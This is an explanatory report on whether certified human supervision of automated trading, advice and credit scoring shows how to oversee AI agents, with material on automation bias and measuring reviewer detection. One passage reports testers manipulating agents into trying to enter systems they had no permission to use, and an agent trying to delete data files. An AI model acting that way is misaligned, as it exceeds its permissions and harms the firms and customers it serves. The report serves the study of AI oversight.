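# Does certified human supervision of automated finance show how to oversee AI agents?

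## What is a certified human supervisor, and what would make the supervision meaningful?

For decades, banks, brokers and fund managers have used software to recommend or make financial decisions, such as when to sell a share, which funds suit a saver and whether an applicant gets a loan. Regulators have mostly allowed this on condition that identifiable people are responsible for the software, and for many roles those people need an exam pass, a licence or a certificate. A certified supervisor here means a person whom a regulator, an examining body or an employer has formally declared fit to supervise a given activity. Firms and governments must now decide who should supervise AI agents, which are systems built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Putting a qualified human in charge is an obvious proposal, and finance has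 done something similar for long enough that its record can be studied.

In UK finance, a certificate records an employer's judgement that a person is "fit and proper" for a role. Under the procedure in *The Certification Regime*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the employer checks this on appointment and at least once a year afterwards, and issues the certificate. The FCA, which regulates how UK financial firms behave, does not approve these people itself. Its *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, the matching chapter of its rulebook, makes the certificate a condition of doing the work. The regime covers eight functions, including algorithmic trading, dealing with clients and managing other certified staff. The FCA's outline of the procedure does not include counting the faulty algorithms or unsuitable recommendations that the person has stopped.

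### Automated advisors and AI agents

An automated advisor is software that recommends or makes financial decisions. Trading algorithms are the fastest kind. One might post the prices at which a firm will buy and sell a share, and revise them many times a second. The trader in charge cannot read every order, but has a screen showing the accumulated position, the profit or loss, and alarms for when either passes a limit. The trader can change the settings or use a kill switch. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys's summary of the UK rules, the switch must withdraw unexecuted orders immediately. It does not reverse trades that have already gone through.

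A robo-adviser works more slowly. A saver fills in an online questionnaire about income, plans and tolerance for loss, and the software picks a portfolio of funds and rebalances it from then on. In the simplest version, no human adviser reads the recommendation before the saver does. Staff see the questionnaire, the rules that turn answers into portfolios, and any accounts the software flags. They can rewrite the rules, call the client or freeze an account, but they cannot easily see when a client's circumstances have recently changed. Incomplete and outdated data are a source of unsuitable recommendations, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard setters.

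Credit-scoring systems estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. A loan officer typically sees the score and the applicant's file, perhaps with a list of the factors that most affected the score. The officer can follow the score or enter an override, a human decision that replaces the system's recommendation. Sometimes no officer is involved in the decision. According to the FSB, several banks have models that approve or decline requests for credit cards and car loans. The first employee to look at a refusal may then be the one who handles the complaint.

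An AI agent is a system built on an LLM that plans its own steps, rather than following steps written beforehand, and carries them out using tools such as a database or a payment system, with little or no human input between steps. The FSB's definition of agentic AI is broader because it does not require a language model. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes six types of agent that US brokers have begun to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees those brokers, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on.

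In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts approve or reject each rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in six months. The case is good evidence that the agent is useful, but it doesn't show what the analysts add, because the FSB doesn't report how many proposals they rejected or corrected.

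That agent is also easy to supervise, because it produces a finished rule that can be held until a person responds. Others may take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal, and the FSB points out that they can err at any of them. If each of 200 steps carried an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Many such errors would be harmless, but a person who approved only the last step would have looked at just one of the 200. People can also induce errors deliberately. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an account of the FSB's final report, describes a life insurer whose testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

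In its June draft guidance, the FSB suggested that firms adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped this suggestion from the final guidance, published in October, and instead advised firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A certificate of fitness is also a human-resources control, so it can improve the supervision of agents only through its effect on the human supervisor.

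### What exactly a person supervises

A loan officer who accepts or refuses an application supervises a single decision. A trader monitoring automated trading supervises a stream of decisions, most of which nobody will review individually, and watches for patterns, such as losses that mount too quickly or a position that should not be there. These tasks require different skills, so a loan officer who notices a fact that makes one applicant a better risk than the score suggests may still miss that the scores as a whole have drifted.

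Other people supervise the design. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the UK rules on algorithmic trading, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the launch of a trading algorithm and any substantial update to it. Another article of the same regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, requires a designated person to review material changes to the live trading environment before the firm makes them, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. *Testing and deployment*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's supervisor of banks, is more detailed. The PRA expects a competent team that did not write the code to test it, and it wants firms to classify any variation of an algorithm, even a regional one, as a new algorithm with its own tests and approval. These supervisors make their decisions before the algorithm trades, so they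 don't see the individual trades that go wrong, but a good decision can prevent thousands of bad trades if the tests anticipated the fault.

The FCA has a separate certification function for people who manage certified employees. Such a manager may never examine an algorithm's output, and the firm could still truthfully say that a certified person supervises its trading.

Approving a single decision can in effect mean approving a design. When the fraud analysts approve a rule that their bank's agent has drafted, they formally make one decision, but the rule then applies to the millions of payments the bank processes every day. A few minutes would not be much time to review such a rule.

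### The forms of oversight

The FSB lists six common forms of human oversight, which firms may combine.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approval of a health insurance claim |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically, or only where necessary | A chatbot handles routine enquiries; staff take over when the customer seems frustrated |
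| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its limits and manage its overall effect | Systems with high autonomy, such as AI agents |
| AI in the loop | Monitor performance with the help of other AI tools, and keep control of the response | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system, at once or by degrees | Disabling algorithmic trading |
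| Contestability | Hear appeals against the system's outputs and put wrong ones right | A customer appeals against the refusal of a loan |

A human in the loop supervises single decisions. The FSB recommends this where accuracy matters more than speed, which rules it out for the price-posting algorithm. A human on the loop supervises a stream of decisions, but definitions of the term differ. The FSB applies it to people who intervene from time to time or when something calls for it, whereas *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand's AI Forum, reserves it for people who monitor the system's behaviour in real time. A firm that glanced at its chatbot once a week might meet the FSB's definition but would fail the AI Forum's, so a rule that required only a "human on the loop" would leave unclear how closely the firm had to monitor the system.

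Human in command is close to supervision of the design. With AI in the loop, staff who work from alerts know only what the alerting software shows them, so an error that raises no alert is likely to pass. The kill switch and contestability are the forms that allow for failure. A kill switch limits damage already under way. An appeal comes later and relies on the affected person to notice that something is wrong, which a saver in a mildly unsuitable portfolio may not do for years. None of the six forms is supervision of the supervisors, which the FSB treats separately by recommending that firms assess whether their human overseers are effective.

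### Meaningful and nominal oversight

One misconception that weakens oversight, according to the FSB, is that human involvement is enough to ensure it. The FSB considers oversight meaningful when the people involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and nominal when it exists on paper or for the sake of "tick-the-box" compliance. It also says that effective oversight has a tangible positive impact by improving decisions, preventing harm, or providing redress for those who suffered it. A firm can use job descriptions and pay schemes to show that its reviewers have authority and a reason to use it, but to show an impact it would have to compare outcomes with and without the reviewers, or find some other way to learn what they catch.

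Two loan officers might each approve all 100 applications that a scoring system recommends to them in a day. One has the full files, can refuse a loan without permission, and learns when an approved loan goes bad. The other sees only the scores, needs a manager's signature to depart from them, and earns a bonus for clearing the queue. The first officer may be examining the applications, but the second is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection. Their records for the day are identical, as they should be if all 100 recommendations were sound. Their decisions could reveal the difference only in cases where the software was wrong.

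Some regulators doubt that approval of individual decisions deserves as much emphasis as it gets. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. This makes sense because a person who will answer for the results has an incentive to check carefully. But accountability doesn't give that person the ability or time to find errors, and it takes effect mainly after the harm is done. The FSB's final guidance in October leaves room for both ideas. It calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and, as The Express Tribune reported, for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek human approval. Supervisors could well give more attention to a few important approvals than to a constant flow of trivial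 ones.

### From certificate to effect

For a certificate to change what happens to a customer or a market, six things have to be true at once:

1. The person is competent to judge this particular system.
2. The person sees the facts that would reveal an error.
3. The person has time to examine them.
4. The person notices the error.
5. The person may act on it.
6. The person acts soon enough to prevent or repair the harm.

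The FSB's "ability" covers roughly the first four links, and "authority" is the fifth. Incentive is not listed separately because it affects several links, especially whether people look closely and whether they use their authority. The FSB's three-part test leaves out speed, although the FSB warns in its discussion of agents that staff may be unable to intervene in time.

A certificate covers the first link in this chain, the supervisor's competence, while the employer's software, staffing and internal rules determine most of the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of the six links holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold. The supervisor then stops 0.9⁶ of the errors, or about 53%. Perfect competence would raise that only to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the supervisor instead had time to examine only one case in ten, they would stop 10% of the errors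 even if every other link were perfect.

Being generally fit for a role evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to question a specific piece of software. Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms' Risk Controls Under the Microscope* reports that when the FCA reviewed ten trading firms, it found that compliance staff at some of them lacked the technical knowledge to challenge what the algorithms did. At other firms, compliance staff had that knowledge and played a strong part in monitoring.

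The links about facts and time are harder to maintain when software prepares the material that people review. A regional bank in the FSB's case studies uses generative AI to extract data from the documents of small businesses seeking loans, and to draft the credit narrative for a human approver. The time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracted financial data with above 80% accuracy, so almost a fifth of the data could be wrong, and an approver who reads only the narrative cannot tell which parts. In the bank's tests, the system matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and signs of possible fraud. That is reassuring about the software, but it may also lead the approver to stop checking. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or miss a problem the system did not flag, affects the fourth link.

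How quickly a supervisor must act depends on the business. Another bank in the same collection has a model that warns of trouble among small-business borrowers. In 2022 it identified over 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before repayments faltered, which gave staff time to call the borrowers and restructure their debt. More than 80% of the borrowers it flagged avoided default, though some would presumably have recovered without help, and the FSB does not say how many healthy businesses staff called. The trader with the price-posting algorithm may have only seconds to act, and an agent with access to a payment system could finish its task before anyone opens the log.

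Each of the six links can be tested separately to see whether it holds in practice. Trading, investment advice and credit strain different links, so the three together are a better guide to supervising AI agents than any one alone.

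## What do the rules require of people who supervise automated trading and advice?

Regulators of automated trading specify in some detail who the supervisors are and what they can stop. They are much vaguer about how many algorithms one person may watch or how many faults that person should catch. In automated advice, once software has replaced the adviser, the rules may not require anyone still involved to hold a certificate. The rules for credit scoring come more from data protection law, which gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions.

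### The UK certificate for algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading is one of the eight UK functions for which an employer must issue a certificate. Under section 27.8 of the FCA's SYSC rules, an employee performs this function by approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, having significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of its compliance, or deciding whether it complies. Compliance includes following the rules of the exchanges to which the firm connects, and both monitoring and deciding on compliance include validation and stress testing.

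Deployment includes amending part of an algorithm and introducing an algorithm that already runs on one exchange to another where the firm has never traded. This applies whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it. An algorithm that can send orders is already deployed, even if it has not yet sent any.

The second activity is managing the monitoring, which is different from watching the screen. A trader who watches the screen may still need a certificate, because the FCA has a separate function for proprietary traders (those who trade with the firm's own money) whose activity might significantly harm the firm or its customers. An analyst who watches the alarms and passes them on may not need one. In that case the certified person is the analyst's manager, who may not be present when an alarm sounds.

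The FCA's guidance also explains who has approved an algorithm when several people sign. Suppose an analyst approves an update and the head of the trading desk countersigns. If the head has to review the analyst's decision in detail, only the head has approved the update. If the firm's procedures let the head sign without a detailed review, both have approved it and both need certificates. Two people who sign off different aspects, such as the code and the market rules, also both count as approvers.

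This sensibly keeps the person who examined the algorithm inside the regime, but it also means that a signature without a detailed review still counts as an approval under the rule. A firm's certified approvers may therefore include people who do little more than sign.

The definition of the algorithmic trading function doesn't mention an exam. Some other functions require a qualification, but the FCA counts people as performing those functions while they are still in training, and their employer can certify them before they qualify.

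### The plan to abolish the certificate

The certificate may not last much longer. In April, the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) relaxed the procedure, so employers may now issue certificates by email, fold the yearly reassessment into staff appraisals, and do less when nothing has changed since the previous year. On 10 July the FCA also stopped requiring overlapping certificates for the same person, which it expected to remove about 15% of certified roles.

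In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published the same month, the government went further and committed to removing the certification regime from primary legislation, along with the duty to recertify staff every year. A significant majority of respondents to its consultation supported this. Firms with many certified staff said they carry out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that offered little assurance beyond what firms already document. A small minority said that the regime reinforces accountability below the most senior level, and that standards could become inconsistent without it, particularly at smaller firms.

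Many of the 58 respondents were firms that pay for the assessments, or their trade associations, so their view of the certificate's value isn't neutral. FIA EPTA (2025) strongly supported the change. It represents firms that trade with their own money and so employ many of the people who approve algorithms. Even after ten years of the regime, neither side seems to have given the Treasury a count of the unsuitable people that certification had kept out, or of the errors that certified people had stopped.

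On 22 October 2026 the regulators published detailed proposals to end certification for about 139,000 people. These people perform about 261,000 certification functions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA estimates that the whole package, which also reduces approvals of senior managers, would save firms £229.9 million a year. Employers would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable. The FCA acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer preventive tools, which would raise risk, and it relies on firms' continuing duties and the accountability of senior managers as safeguards. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill. The Lloyd's Market Association, an insurance trade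 body, has called for faster implementation, according to Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026).

Under the proposals, a UK firm would still need competent people to approve its algorithms, but it would no longer have to certify those people. The more specific duties come from a different legal instrument.

### The technical standard on algorithmic trading

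*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, is an EU law that the UK kept after leaving the EU. It covers far more of the chain from competence to timely action than the certificate does.

It sets different standards of competence for different staff. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. The firm must employ "a sufficient number of staff" with the skills to manage its algorithms. The firm must also specify those skills itself, keep them current through training, and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must also know how to follow up automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the traders.

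RTS 6 also contains the rule, described earlier, that a person designated by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update of an algorithm. That rule applies only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. The firm must record who made each material change to the software and who approved it, so that an investigator can later trace a fault to those people. It must also set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm can build up, and the number of instruments it can trade and exchanges it can use.

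The trader in charge must monitor the algorithm in real time while it is running. So must the risk management function or an independent risk control function, whose staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Requiring both makes sense because the trader knows the strategy best but may also have the strongest reason to believe that a losing algorithm is about to recover. However, the standard doesn't prevent them from relying on the same screen, so both could miss the same fault.

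The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The people who receive the alert must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible. According to a recital, which explains the purpose of the rules, "as soon as possible" allows for a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. The rules therefore set no fixed maximum for review latency, the time from a problem arising to a human action that stops or corrects it. An algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before an on-time alert appeared, and another 60,000 if the trader then took a minute to understand it.

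Automatic controls have to cover that interval. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and to limit how many messages they send. A throttle must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated member of staff can turn the strategy back on. Engineers distinguish a hard block, which stops an action whatever the operator does, from a soft block, which is a warning the operator can dismiss. The blocks in RTS 6 fall between the two. A firm can release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it.

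As a last resort, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders with a kill switch. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The firm must also test its communication channels periodically, including out of hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. This is one of the few tests the standard requires of the human part of the system.

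A firm can understand these requirements and still not meet them. CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that most trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review understood their obligations under RTS 6 well, but their compliance varied significantly, even after the FCA allowed for differences in size and complexity. Charles Russell Speechlys note that the review introduced no new rules.

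### The American approach

US brokers answer to FINRA, the self-regulatory body where Ruppert works, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA Rule 3110 sets the basic duty to supervise, which covers all of a broker's securities business and doesn't treat software separately. A firm must maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law. For each type of business, it must designate a registered principal (a supervisor who has usually passed a further exam) and give that person the authority to do the job. It must also make reasonable efforts to check that its supervisors have suitable experience or training.

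FINRA Rule 3110 requires a registered principal to review all of a firm's securities transactions and to record the review in writing. No one could examine every trade at a firm that makes thousands a second, so FINRA's supplementary material lets firms use a risk-based system in which the principal doesn't have to review each one in detail. The written record shows that a review took place, but how much a person looked at depends on the filter the firm chose to select trades for review.

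The American rule is stricter than RTS 6 about incentives. With limited exceptions, supervisors may not report to the people they supervise, and those people may not decide a supervisor's pay or continued employment. RTS 6 keeps the independent monitor out of the trader's chain of command, but its monitoring provisions don't mention pay.

Since January 2017, FINRA has also required some developers of trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. The rule covers anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and similar securities, and anyone responsible for supervising or directing that work day to day. A lead developer has to register, but a junior programmer who writes part of the code to the lead's specification normally does not. In the UK, by contrast, a developer who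 doesn't approve deployment or decide on compliance can stay outside the algorithmic trading function. The American exam covers trading rules and market practice. Studying for it can teach a developer to recognise an unlawful order, but the exam doesn't test whether the developer could find the fault in a program.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, relies less on the individual. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders before they enter the market if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, with limited exceptions, and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place, whereas British employers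 certify a person. Certifying the controls seems more relevant for automated trading, which can do its damage in under a minute, although the certificate's value depends on how thorough the annual review was.

### Automated advice and the missing supervisor

In the UK, an employee who deals with clients may need a certificate under the client-dealing function, which covers giving investment advice, arranging deals and managing portfolios. The FCA makes an exception for people who deal, arrange or help to manage investments in roles that don't require significant discretion, judgement or technical skill. Its guidance, as amended on 6 April 2026, says the exception is likely to cover a role that is "simple or largely automated".

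Someone who personally advises clients still needs the certificate, because the FCA considers that advising requires judgement and skill. At a robo-adviser, software may have replaced that judgement. One remaining employee might answer questions about the online form while another places the trades the software selects. Quite possibly neither needs a certificate.

The same guidance excludes roles involved in providing targeted support from the client-dealing function, whether or not they are automated. Targeted support, which UK firms have been able to offer since April 2026, allows a firm to suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of customers with similar circumstances, such as savers who hold a lot of cash.

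This makes some sense, because certifying a clerk who has no choices to make would waste money. But it is awkward for oversight, because the less freedom a firm gives its staff to depart from the software, the less likely they are to need a certificate.

Other functions can fill part of the gap. For example, the head of a significant business unit needs a certificate. But a manager who would need one only for supervising certified staff no longer needs it once no certified staff remain. The algorithmic trading function covers only algorithms used in trading. A firm may therefore need someone certified for that function to approve a small change to the algorithm that buys shares, but not to approve the algorithm that decides which customers should own them.

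Australia's training standards for financial advice applied to human advisers, so a firm whose software gave all the advice might have had nobody who met them. The country's securities regulator closed this gap in 2016 with Regulatory Guide 255 on digital advice. The regulator expects at least one of the firm's responsible managers to meet the advisers' standard. The firm should also have someone who understands the reasoning, risks and rules behind its algorithms, and someone suitably qualified to review the advice they produce. It should test the algorithms, control who can change them, and be able to suspend the advice when it finds an error. One qualified manager could satisfy the first expectation however many customers the firm has, so the guide ensures that the firm has expertise, but not that anyone applies it to a particular recommendation.

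Canadian regulators kept a person more involved with each client. Staff Notice 31-342, published in 2015, gave online advisers no exemption from the ordinary conditions of registration. An advising representative, who is individually registered and must meet education and experience requirements, remains responsible for deciding whether a portfolio suits the client. The representative doesn't have to speak to every client, but the notice describes questionnaires that detect inconsistent answers and prompt a call, such as when a client claims a high tolerance for risk but plans to spend the money next year.

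This is more demanding than the Australian model, and it makes a named professional responsible for each client's result. It also makes the representative rely on the questionnaire. A client whose answers are consistent but out of date may never trigger a call, and a representative with a long queue has reason to focus on the clients who do.

### Caseloads and detection rates

None of these rules limits how many algorithms, clients or alerts one person may supervise. They also don't set a minimum detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects), and neither does the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

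A few provisions come close to limiting a supervisor's caseload. When FINRA's current supervision rule took effect in 2014, it included a presumption that one principal would be the on-site supervisor of only one main supervisory office. But this counts offices rather than algorithms, and a single office might run a few algorithms or hundreds.

RTS 6 comes closest to requiring firms to measure detection. Firms must review their automated surveillance for market manipulation at least once a year, including how well it minimises false positives and false negatives. A false negative is a suspicious trade that raises no alert, so a firm that took this seriously would have to estimate what its software misses. The requirement doesn't cover errors by the staff who read the alerts and decide which to dismiss.

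The annual stress test also doesn't clearly require firms to test their human supervisors. Firms must check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Real-time monitoring is among the controls they have to test, so a firm could use the exercise to find out whether its staff keep up when alerts double. But the article specifies loads only for messages and trades, and a firm could reasonably read it as a test of its computers.

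RTS 6 could require each firm to set its own staffing ratio, meaning the number of systems or alerts for each reviewer, and to show that errors still get caught at that ratio, just as it already requires firms to specify the skills their staff need. A single limit for all firms would be too strict for someone watching fifty copies of a simple algorithm and too lax for someone watching five complicated ones. It would also fit poorly with RTS 6, which repeatedly ties its requirements to the nature, scale and complexity of the business.

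In the table, "open" means that the rule leaves the matter to the firm or doesn't address it.

| Rule | Role | Knowledge | Time | Staffing | Power to stop | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, SYSC 27.8 (UK) | Approvers of trading algorithms; people who manage monitoring or decide on compliance | Fitness in the employer's judgement | Open | Open | Approval before launch; open afterwards | Open |
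| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Designated approver; trader and independent risk staff as monitors | General understanding for compliance staff; technical knowledge for those who manage algorithms | Alert within five seconds; "timely" human response | "Sufficient" | Immediate cancellation of all unexecuted orders | Annual validation and stress tests; open for human detection |
| FINRA Rule 3110 (US) | Registered principal for each type of business | Registration, with suitable experience or training | Open | Open, apart from the presumption about offices | Authority to carry out the role | Written evidence of review; open for detection |
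| FINRA trader registration (US) | Lead designers of algorithms and their daily supervisors | Exam on trading rules and practice | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| SEC market access rule (US) | Chief executive, who certifies the controls | Open | Rejection before the order enters the market | Open | Automatic blocks under the broker's control | Annual review of the controls; open for human detection |
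| Regulatory Guide 255 (Australia) | Responsible manager; person who understands the algorithms; reviewer of advice | Advisers' training standard for at least one manager | Open | "Adequate", without a number | Suspension of faulty advice | Testing of algorithms and review of advice; no required rate |
| Staff Notice 31-342 (Canada) | Advising representative | Individual registration | Open | Open | Representative decides on suitability | Open |

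## Why do reviewers approve wrong outputs, and how can it be measured?

Early psychological research on how people miss automated systems' errors was mostly in aviation, where pilots have long supervised autopilots and warning systems. The experiments covered two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission by following bad advice, such as refusing a sound applicant because of a low credit score when the file shows that the score includes someone else's debts. A trader makes an error of omission by missing a problem the system did not flag, for example by leaving a faulty algorithm running because no alarm has sounded.

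### How automation bias works

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick produced both errors in one experiment. Students did a simulated flying task, some with gauges alone and some with gauges and a computerised aid that announced events needing a response. The gauges were always right, and the aid was right most of the time. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with gauges alone. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

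Professional pilots did no better in a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published a year earlier. They missed about 55% of the failures that came without a warning. When they received a false engine-fire message, nearly all of them shut the engine down even though the other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and based their explanation mainly on attention. Roughly, when a system is right many times in a row, the operator comes to expect it to be right and, having other work to do, looks at the underlying information less often. This saves effort and usually does no harm, which strengthens the habit. When the system then makes a mistake, the operator may not look at the information that contradicts the output, may look without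 taking it in, or may notice the conflict and trust the system anyway. Unless somebody discovers the mistake later, the operator learns only that the approval went smoothly.

These failures need different remedies. Putting the applicant's file next to the score helps an officer who would not otherwise open it, but does little for one who reads the file and assumes the score reflects information missing from it.

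Radiologists follow bad advice even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

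Disagreeing with software also takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. A bank that asks its loan officers to justify each override in writing, but not each approval, creates the same imbalance.

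Errors of omission are hard to study because the reviewer has to notice something absent, and some experiments leave them out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, measures only how often people follow wrong advice. The evidence on whether omissions are harder to catch is mixed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 51% of planted errors in which the system reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it missed something that was. But in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. Perhaps this is because doctors have a clear idea of what a good reply should contain, which someone reviewing an AI agent's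 200-step task may not have.

### Complacency and rare faults

Complacency is the habit of checking a reliable system too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with volunteers who monitored an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability detected 82%. The complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Firms that assign review to people with other duties will therefore probably get the least careful checking when the software has been performing steadily.

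Firms still have reason to prefer more reliable software, because it can leave fewer errors even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 82% of the errors, which leaves 1.8 errors per 100 cases. If a better system errs in only 1% of cases and the reviewer's detection rate drops to 33%, about 0.7 remain. The reviewer now contributes much less, though, and a safety case that assumed an 82% detection rate for the new system would badly underestimate the errors that remain.

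Checking less is sensible when errors are rare, but harmful when reviewers underestimate the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as the reviewers. When the models were told in the prompt that 3% of drafts contained errors, but 30% actually did, they looked up no facts in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they looked up facts at least once in every review. These results don't measure human behaviour, but they suggest that fatigue isn't the only reason for skipped checks. Supervising may also make certified reviewers less competent over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears away the expertise and alertness that oversight requires.

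Even people who examine every case miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Finance is mostly closer to the second case, because a firm is unlikely to use an automated advisor that is wrong half the time.

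Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed slightly more. If three independent reviewers each catch an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors, the majority catches only 35%. If any reviewer can reject an output alone, two such reviewers catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, though they also reject more good outputs. Real reviewers gain less than this because they tend to miss the same cases.

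### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from their willingness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the human oversight of AI. The theory starts with two proportions:

- Detection rate: H = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs
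- False-alarm rate: F = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects anything more suspicious than a certain level, called the response threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs make. If the impressions in each group follow a normal curve (the familiar bell shape) with the same spread, then:

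- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A high c means the reviewer rejects an output only when strongly suspicious of it.

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs. A therefore makes 12 justified rejections and 49 false alarms, and approves 939 outputs, or 93.9%. Reviewer B also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs but catches only 5% of the errors. B makes one justified rejection and 49 false alarms, and approves 950 outputs, or 95%.

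A's sensitivity is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9. B's is zero because B rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. B could have done as well by rejecting every twentieth output without reading it. Yet their approval rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points. If each decision is independent, B would have the lower approval rate by chance in about one comparison in eight.

The table compares them with other reviewers of the same 1,000 outputs. The "lenient" and "strict" versions of A have the same sensitivity as A but different thresholds.

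| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 93.9% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 95.0% |
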